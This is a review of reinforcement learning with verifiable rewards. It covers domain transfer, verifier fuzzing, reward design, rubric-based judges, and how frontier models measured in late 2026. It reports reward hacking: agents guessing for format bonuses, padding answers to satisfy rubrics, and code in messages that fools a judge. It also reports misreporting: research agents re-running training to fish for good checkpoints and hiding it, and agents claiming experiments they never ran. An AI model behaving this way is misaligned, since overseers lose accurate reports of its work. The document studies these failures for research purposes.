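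Averages can hide losses in particular domains. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares mixing with two ways of combining experts, merging and distillation. Merging adds part of each expert's weight changes to the original model's weights. Distillation trains one model on its own responses, using target probabilities from the expert for each domain. The table shows some of the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

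| Model | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | BFCL v3 (tool use) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 57.0 |
| Separate expert for each domain | 52.3 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| Merged experts | 54.9 | 41.0 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| Mixed training | 53.0 | 39.8 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Distilled experts | 51.2 | 47.3 | 72.4 | 63.3 |

The three combined models' average scores were within 1.4 points of one another, but the model trained on the mixture lost almost half of the expert's gain on IFBench. The science and programming problems in the mixture could help with mathematics. Training on other domains did little for instruction following, so that skill depended mostly on its own prompts, which made up only 19% of the mixture. A larger share of these prompts would probably have improved instruction following but made the model worse at something else.

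The changes to the weights followed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues compared the directions of the experts' changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a middle layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, mathematics and science had a similarity of about 0.022, while every pair that included instruction following or tool use was within about 0.002 of zero. All of these similarities are small, which helps explain why merging the experts can preserve much of what each one learned.

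Training in one domain can also lower performance in another. Instruction-following training lowered the same model's tool-use score by 9.8 points, and the loss grew as training went on. Wang and colleagues saw no such drop with similar training data. Their model started with a tool-use score of only 50.1, compared with 63.9 for the first model, so it may have had less tool-use skill to lose.

When a model is trained on one domain after another, later training can undo earlier gains. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, while the reverse order gave 78% and 25%. Science training alone had raised the science score from about 10% to 38%, so the later mathematics training removed almost half of that gain. With three domains, the average score ranged from 56% to 69% depending on the order, and training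 on a mix of the domains reached 72%.

Training on domains in a good order can still beat simply mixing them. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions, then ran RLVR on mathematics and finally on a mix of all the domains. The model averaged 61.3 across six domains, compared with 57.7 without the mathematics RLVR and 55.1 with only the final stage. The full version had more stages of training, which may account for part of its lead. The final mixed stage also restored the programming ability that the mathematics stage had reduced.

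The order of training also matters when a developer combines a verifier with a reward model. When Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics first and chat second, the model reached 83.2 on MATH-500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When they trained on chat first, the later mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. The model scored about 80 on Arena-Hard, another chat test, with either order, so the loss may be specific to AlpacaEval 2. Mixing mathematics and chat in a single run, with the reward model scoring both, kept the MATH-500 gain and most of the chat gain.

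### Applying the results to frontier models

The models in these training experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen family, whose pretraining data appears to include some of the older mathematics tests. Within that range, size made little difference to the pattern. Cheng and colleagues found very similar transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues found that the reward model's advantage in chat was at least as large at 8 billion as at 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger and train for much longer, so these comparisons are weak evidence about them.

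Frontier developers also train on many domains and use reward models alongside verifiers, so they care less about whether mathematics training alone improves conversation than about whether training on hundreds of kinds of task improves performance on the ones they left out. The experiments tested few tasks that were left out of training. Wu and colleagues found no loss in two of them, factual recall and reasoning over documents of about 100,000 tokens. The researchers in these studies did not measure whether a model had become better at negotiating a contract or choosing a research direction. They tested conversation by having a judge model compare single replies with another model's.

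The results help explain gaps in a model's abilities more than they help predict them. If a frontier model is poor at some task, it may have had little direct training on it. More training on mathematics would probably not help if the task resembles the tool use or logic puzzles in these experiments. Training on the task itself might help quickly, since 5,000 logic problems raised a small model's score from 21% to 98%. That training was possible because a program could generate the puzzles and check the answers. For tasks that a program can't check, developers need another source of reward.

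## Changing the reward to broaden what is learned

Training improves mainly what the reward measures, so a developer who wants a broader range of abilities has to measure more of them, or measure them better. Developers can write programs that check more than most verifiers do, and they can use language models to judge work that no program can check, but a reward that covers more tasks usually scores more answers incorrectly.

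### Testing the verifier before training

A verifier is software, so developers can look for its bugs before a model finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing, which means testing a program with many awkward inputs. Ray's tool generates particular types of wrong responses, such as ones that mention the right number but give a different final answer, call the wrong tool with the right fields, or print the expected output instead of returning it. The tool runs each response through the verifier and through a stricter one. If the original verifier accepts a response that the stricter one rejects, the original probably has a bug.

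To test this, Ray wrote three faulty verifiers. They accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then added fixes one at a time. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. The most useful fix for tool calls was checking the values passed to the tool, while code benefited most from ignoring printed output and adding hidden tests.

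Ray wrote both the bugs and the fixes, so the fall in error rates to zero is unsurprising and less informative than the speed of the search. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed pool of responses needed at most two tries to find one that the faulty mathematics verifier wrongly accepted. When a search procedure optimized responses for that verifier's reward, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct. Ray did not train a language model, so the experiment shows how easy such bugs are to find but not how often training would exploit them.

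Ray also tested Math-Verify, a widely used open-source program for comparing mathematical answers. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted every correct response. However, it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, while Math-Verify could read 90, so it might reject valid answers in formats that Ray did not test. A third program accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works unless the verifier also accepts correct answers.

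This matters more when the same answer can be written in many ways. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a training set whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. They also collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people judge which was right. o3 was right in 94% of cases. Math-Verify's precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted 88 of these answers and wrongly rejected 70. All 168 answers were disputed, so its usual error rate is much lower.

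The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three different verifiers on each of two problem sets. The table shows the model's average score on math and science tests.

| Verifier used in training | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify, a program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier, a small model trained to compare answers | 29.9 | 9.5 |
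| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for numerical answers, but only the large model worked well as a verifier for complex ones. The small model agreed with people on 83% of the disputed answers, but training with it made the policy worse.

The form of the answer also affects what a model learns. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote multiple-choice, numerical and complex-answer problems on the same topics. Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to check, but the model trained on them averaged 25.2, compared with 31.2 for numerical and 31.8 for complex answers. It scored lowest even on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, at 29.3 against about 43.5 for the other two. The researchers suspect that it learned to work backwards from the options instead of deriving the answer.

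A developer can also vary the test, as in the logic puzzle check that renamed the trains. Hidden tests and varied conditions make cheating harder, but they don't extend training to work whose results can't be checked.

### Adding parts to the reward

A reward can depend on more than whether the final answer is correct. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style, consistency and length as things a developer might also reward, and cites 2026 reports from Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi. The developer must decide how much each part should count, and a bad choice can let the model earn more reward by neglecting the main task.

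Suppose a search agent can either research a question or guess. Research leads to a correct answer 30% of the time, but half of all attempts run out of time before giving any answer. A guess is correct only 5% of the time but always comes in the required format. A correct answer earns 1 point, and the developer adds a bonus for any answer in the required format.

| Format bonus | Average reward for research | Average reward for guessing |
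|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With any bonus above 0.5, guessing earns more reward than research. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained the search agent for Amazon's Rufus-Air. They gave a bonus for putting an answer in a box, and the model learned to get it by guessing without using any tools, so they removed the bonus.

A small bonus can also dominate the update, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of 16 attempts is correct and the others earn nothing, the correct attempt's advantage is +3.75. If no attempt is correct but one earns a format bonus of 0.1, that attempt's advantage is also +3.75. On a question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and in those groups the format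 bonus alone determines the update.

Partial credit from an unreliable judge causes the same problem, because a grading error of 0.1 can count as much as a correct answer. Chang and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation for the search agent. With everything else unchanged, the run without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched check, ending at 64.8, compared with 58.7 for the run with it.

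The researchers' final reward gives positive credit only if the agent has made at least two successful tool calls. It cuts the score by up to half for badly formed calls, and takes off 0.1 point if the agent runs out of budget without answering. The two-call rule encourages the agent to consult sources, but an agent could still run two pointless searches and answer from memory, so the researchers inspect attempts for this by hand. Credit for abstaining also needs care, because with too much of it the agent would score higher by declining than by answering.

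Developers can also reward intermediate steps. Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of required actions, and checks the actions' order and timing. It doesn't penalize the agent for reading. This method catches an agent that adds an event in the wrong place and then corrects it, which a check of the final state would miss. But people have to write the list of required actions for every task. For Rufus-Air's general tool-use training, Chang and colleagues avoided this work by checking only the final state.

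### Rubrics and language models as judges

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. A judge model decides whether the response meets each one. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is negative for things the response should avoid. If gₖ is 1 when the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise, the reward is

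R = [Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights] / Σ |wₖ|.

For example, a response to a medical question might be graded on three criteria: advising urgent care (+5), mentioning a drug interaction (+3) and giving a wrong dose (−2). A response that advises urgent care and gives no wrong dose, but doesn't mention the interaction, scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. The score reflects which parts of the response were good, and the trainer can use it like any other reward.

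A judge can also work without a written rubric. In Reinforcement Learning with a Language Model as Reward Model (RLLM), Aggarwal and colleagues first train the judge. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, makes 16 attempts at each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B marks them right or wrong. The judge, a larger model called Qwen3-32B, learns by reinforcement learning to reason about each attempt and give the same verdict as GPT-OSS-120B. This stage is itself RLVR, because a program can check whether the two verdicts match. The judge then scores new attempts by the policy, which trains on the scores.

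The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training on 3,000 problems whose answers a program can't reliably check.

| Source of the reward | Had the reference answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2 |
| Best of three ordinary reward models | No | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B judging its own attempts | No | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B without judge training | No | 41.9 |
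| Qwen3-32B with judge training | No | 43.4 |
| Math-Verify | Yes | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with judge training | Yes | 43.2 |

The trained judge was about as useful with or without the reference answer. It beat Math-Verify by 7.6 points here but by only 1.2 on problems with easily checked answers, so it helps most where Math-Verify fails. Its advantage over ordinary reward models may come partly from size, since those had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model acting as judge did no better than they did. But the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did better when judging its own work, so the ability to reason before scoring also seems to help.

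These tests were still mathematics, where a judge can work out the answer itself. Aggarwal and colleagues also report better results than the other methods on chat tests after training on 1,000 chat prompts. Other language models judged the chat tests and may share the training judge's preferences.

### How models exploit a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how much of the improvement from rubric rewards is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation, the same responses were also marked against the same rubrics by a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were not used in training.

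Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. The last column of the table shows the change in overall quality on a seven-point scale, as rated by judges who compared responses without seeing the rubric.

| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate | Change in overall quality |
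|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The rise in the measured rate of exploitation under the weaker judge is better evidence of exploitation than the level of that rate. An unreliable judge can newly credit a criterion just because its verdicts are inconsistent, which would produce a high rate even if the policy had learned nothing. A separate test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, supports the finding. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation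 under the weaker judge.

Both judges wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors.

Even a perfect judge would not make up for what the rubrics leave out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric that lists the facts a good answer needs still can't list every possible false or irrelevant statement.

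This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing the rubrics. HealthBench scores can't show whether it is correct either, because about three quarters of the benchmark's own weight rewards including content. All the judges were language models, and each configuration was run only once.

Rufus-Air's training supports the explanation. Chang and colleagues first trained it to follow instructions using criteria that covered only what a response had to do, with a reward only for meeting all of them, and its responses became shorter. When they added criteria for optional content, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the model wrote long, repetitive responses aimed at meeting as many criteria as possible.

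Irrelevant text can also make a judge fail. Froger and colleagues used an early version of the Gaia2 verifier as a reward for search questions, where it grades only the agent's message to the user. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. In one example, it was supposed to name the person who appeared most often in a calendar, but its message contained template code for counting calendar events. The code caused the judge to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a general check of the message's style, and they report that this stopped the problem. The fix depended on people noticing this particular trick, so it may not stop others.

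Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They have the policy write responses while it is given the rubric, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those responses drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they were not useful for deciding when to stop.

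### Training with little data or unreliable labels

Sometimes a developer has only a few training problems, or reference answers that are often wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters under these conditions, using problems in mathematics, science and graph theory.

Training on eight problems was enough for a large gain in some models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 29.7 points on MATH-500 over about 300 steps, and at that point training on 2,048 problems instead had brought almost no further benefit. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct nearly reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. It often gave right answers that its written reasoning didn't support, which suggests it was memorizing the eight problems. Some of the Qwen model's gain may come from contamination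 or learning to format answers.

To test the effect of unreliable labels, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models got worse results once at least 50% were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards.

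This is consistent with the damage done by weak judges, because a judge that gives credit for vague statements rewards the same habit on every prompt, while a wrong label rewards only one wrong answer.

A model can learn from its own output without labels. In majority voting, an attempt earns a reward if its answer matches the most common answer in its group of attempts. Only the Qwen models that specialized in mathematics made lasting gains with this reward. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps because it had learned to give the same answer every time, which guarantees agreement. Rewarding a model for being confident led to collapse in every case. Neither reward depends on whether an answer is true, so they can help only if the model is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

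Training before RLVR made a large difference to its results. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on about 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. RLVR then improved the model when it used eight problems, when 70% of the labels were wrong, and when majority voting determined the reward. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect, except for modest gains with the wrong labels. A weak reward may therefore be enough to strengthen an ability the model already has, but another kind of training has to supply that ability first.

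Other methods deal with answers that are hard to compare or expensive to test. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train on long answers such as proofs without having anyone mark them. If x is the problem, c the model's reasoning and a the reference proof, their method raises a lower bound on the probability of the proof:

log π(a | x) ≥ E[log π(a | x, c)], averaged over the reasoning c that the model writes.

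The model thus gets a higher reward for reasoning that makes the reference proof easier to predict. Models trained this way predicted reference proofs better than models trained with supervised learning. That skill is close to what the method trains for, and it doesn't show that the model can write a valid proof of its own.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to propose ways to improve language models. The proposals can be checked, but testing each one takes a lot of compute because it requires training a model. The reward is instead a second model's prediction of the improvement. The developers occasionally run some of the experiments to keep these predictions accurate.

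### Rewarding a set of attempts

A developer can also reward several attempts together, for example by giving every attempt in a set 1 point if at least one is correct. This trains the model for pass@k instead of pass@1 and favors keeping more than one method.

Suppose a model can't tell in advance which of two methods a problem needs. Method A solves 60% of the problems and method B solves the other 40%. If training rewards each attempt separately, the best policy always uses A and solves 60% of the problems, however many attempts it gets. If training instead rewards a pair of attempts when at least one succeeds, the best policy uses A in 60% of attempts and B in the rest. That policy solves 76% of the problems in two attempts, but only 52% in one.

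This reward also shifts training toward harder problems, whereas an ordinary reward gives equal weight to the same improvement on any problem. A small rise in the success rate p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. With eight attempts, that factor is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time.

A model that produces several attempts still needs a way to select the right one. ParaGator, another method from Aggarwal and colleagues, uses a pass@k reward to train a model to write several solutions and a pass@1 reward to train it to combine them into one answer. They report that it beats earlier methods of this kind on competition mathematics and science. On an open-ended task, the model would have to recognize the best attempt without a reference answer, which is the same difficulty a judge faces.

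### What developers combine in practice

Exact checks make few mistakes on simple answers but don't work for most open-ended tasks. Judges can score almost anything, but even the stronger judge in the medical and science runs gave some credit that a whole panel rejected. One solution is to use exact checks where possible and a judge for the rest. The Gaia2 verifier requires an exact match for fixed details, such as which email the agent is replying to, and uses a judge only for free text. On 450 attempts labeled by people, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a judge alone.

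Rufus-Air, from September 2026, shows how one large company combines them. After supervised training, Chang and colleagues trained it in seven stages.

| Stage | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and puzzles | Programs that check the answer |
| Competitive programming | Tests |
| Following instructions | Programs, plus a judge for requirements that they can't check |
| General tool use | A program that checks the final state |
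| Software and command-line work | Tests |
| Web search | A judge that compares the answer with a reference |
| General requests | A reward model, with a penalty for length |

The order of the training stages depends mainly on how easy each reward is to game. Training with the reward model comes last, so the policy has less time to exploit it. For the same reason, DeepSeek had limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training. Instruction following comes early even though a judge scores it, because the model could already do much of this and the researchers saw no serious gaming. This order does not protect what the model has already learned, since later stages change the same parameters.

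The last stage raised Rufus-Air's score on a creative-writing test from 38.6 to 53.0. The standard release of GLM-4.5-Air, which another company trained from the same base model, scored 60.3. Chang and colleagues report results on 20 benchmarks, and the standard release was ahead only on this one. They report creative-writing scores only from just before and just after the last stage, so it isn't clear whether the earlier training on checkable tasks had lowered the score.

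The reward model also limited what the final stage could teach. When the researchers tried more varied prompts, the reward model had trouble scoring the responses, and the policy got worse at science and at following instructions. For similar reasons, they excluded prompts with complicated requirements or tool use. The final stage therefore used simpler, open-ended conversations, mostly ones that the reward model could handle.

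It is harder to know what the leading laboratories do. Chang and colleagues complain that published accounts of this training often resemble system cards, which describe a finished model, and leave out the details another team would need.

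## Where frontier models lead and lag in late 2026

In late 2026, frontier models match or beat skilled people at many technical tasks that a program can check, but they trail experts at several kinds of work that people have to judge. The trailing abilities are improving too, and researchers disagree about whether they will catch up. The answer depends on both how far behind the models are and how fast they are improving, but researchers often have no good way to measure the rate of improvement on open-ended tasks.

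### Time horizons on checkable tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR has people with relevant expertise do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish such a task in much less than 27 hours, and it fails about half of them.

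*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

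METR needed the new tasks because its older ones had become too easy. Most of those took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even an expanded set as nearly saturated by early 2026. If a model solves almost every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range tested, so its horizon is partly extrapolated.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere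 from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR also gives models tasks that no program can score. In one, a model designs new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers grade the designs. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both the ratings and the staff's view come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

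Those statements can both be true if work could meet the bar without being useful, but METR's own ratings are safer to rely on. They show clear improvement from a low level, but not how fast it was, because nobody knows how much better a design has to be to move from one label to the next. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Models' ability to judge arguments is easier to track. Redwood Research built a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which compares the scores that models and experts give to more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. In METR's November results, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

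In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) describes three years of steady, rapid improvement on LMCA and projects that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. He sees similar progress on another Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments.

LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, and a model that does so reliably may still be unable to think of one. A model could also score higher by learning the preferences of the particular experts whose ratings it is compared with. The benchmark is also less "unverifiable" than its subject suggests, because once experts have rated an argument, a program can immediately compare a model's rating with theirs. Developers could therefore train models on such ratings if they paid for enough of them.

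### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete work that its researchers give them, rather than tasks prepared for a benchmark. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

The average hides large differences between kinds of technical work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second group as complex inference coding tasks. (Inference here means running a model after its training.)

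Checkability alone would suggest the opposite order, with better results on the serving tasks than on monitoring training runs. A developer can usually test whether serving code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs, whereas monitoring a training run involves deciding whether something odd in the data matters. The serving tasks may be harder, or depend more on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems. Either way, the gap is as wide as many of the gaps between technical and non-technical work that people cite as evidence of uneven abilities.

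OpenAI's results also show that a long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee a similar one on other work. A model that succeeds about half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of two to four hours on that kind of work, 7 to 14 times shorter than the 27 hours that public models reach on METR's tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

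The gap seems to be larger when the model needs to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate. Naam's estimate of METR's horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He derived the METR figures from a general index of benchmark scores, so the conversion may account for some of the difference.

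The formula for the time horizon helps explain why the gap would grow at 80% success. A model with an ordinary horizon of h reaches 80% success on tasks of length h × 0.25^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. When success depends heavily on the kind of task, as it does at OpenAI, length predicts success less well, so β is smaller and the model is dependable only on much shorter tasks.

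The rise from 23% to 46% may understate or overstate the agents' progress, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. Researchers may give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks the agents do well and do the rest themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

### Designing experiments and inventing methods

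Researchers often say that AI lacks taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures only the last two, using eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model.

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to keep programming skill from affecting the results. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. The first model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor, or 120 hours have passed. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as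 the baseline.

A model's compute multiplier measures how much less computation it needs than the best expert to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

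Progress looks much slower by another measure in the same study. The models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the computation used, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ a lot when extra experiments bring small gains. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.1 has a compute multiplier of 2, but its final score is only 10% better. This explains why the compute multiplier can be much larger than the ratio of final scores, but not why only the compute multiplier has accelerated.

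Despite its name, TasteVal provides little evidence about how models perform on tasks that are hard to check. A program scores each submission on a continuous scale, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. Since the benchmark also supplies the research problem, a model could do very well on it and still be poor at choosing what to study.

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, comes closer to a complete research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after pretraining. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent human-written paper. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000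 hours of processor time and no internet access.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing baseline, but it made training much slower. Comparing scores at similar training times and excluding gains from exploiting chance reduced this to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

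Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the extra runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report didn't mention its own extra runs.

Implementing the idea was also difficult. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and appeared to remember it, yet neither fully matched its result. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments failed.

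InnovationEval's main result can be checked automatically, because a program can measure how well a newly trained model performs. AI systems still score low on it, so automatic scoring isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. The need for a new method seems to matter more. InnovationEval requires one, whereas combining known methods well may be enough in TasteVal. The analysis of METR's tasks weakly supports this too. But InnovationEval has so far used only one paper for comparison, and published papers are a demanding standard because they describe the projects that worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match SDPO. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

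The results are no better in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for extending their own research and a list of conditions that a good paper on it must meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, on subjects such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. A separate integrity check found failures in 114 of them (84%), most often claims of work that the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

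An all-or-nothing standard doesn't measure how close the papers came, so the 135 failures might hide steady improvement, just as pass/fail scores hid the early progress in reproducing the debate experiment. The false claims are a more serious problem, because a scientist may need weeks to discover that an agent never ran the experiment it reported, whereas a programmer can check an agent's claim that its code works by running the tests.

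### A delay or a lower ceiling

The table puts the current level of each ability beside the evidence of change.

| Task | What determines the score | Level in late 2026 | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (METR) | Programs | Time horizon of up to 27 hours | Doubles every 3.6 months |
| Designing experiments (TasteVal) | A program | 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best experts | Efficiency doubles every 3.0 months, final scores every 14.6 |
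| Inventing a training method (InnovationEval) | A program, with people checking the claims | At most 15% of a published method's gain | No earlier round |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks (OpenAI) | OpenAI's estimate of unaided success | 46% | 23% seven months earlier |
| Judging arguments (LMCA) | Comparison with experts' ratings | Below experts | Would match experts in early to mid-2028 if the trend continues |
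| Designing evaluations (METR) | METR's researchers | "Borderline above the bar" | "Clearly below the bar" a year earlier |

Nobody disputes that most of these abilities are improving. The philosopher Toby Ord expects harder-to-check abilities to follow a different curve from mathematics and code and to level off at a lower level, while Anthropic expects abilities to rise together. Todd says AI is "just a couple of years behind" on harder-to-verify tasks.

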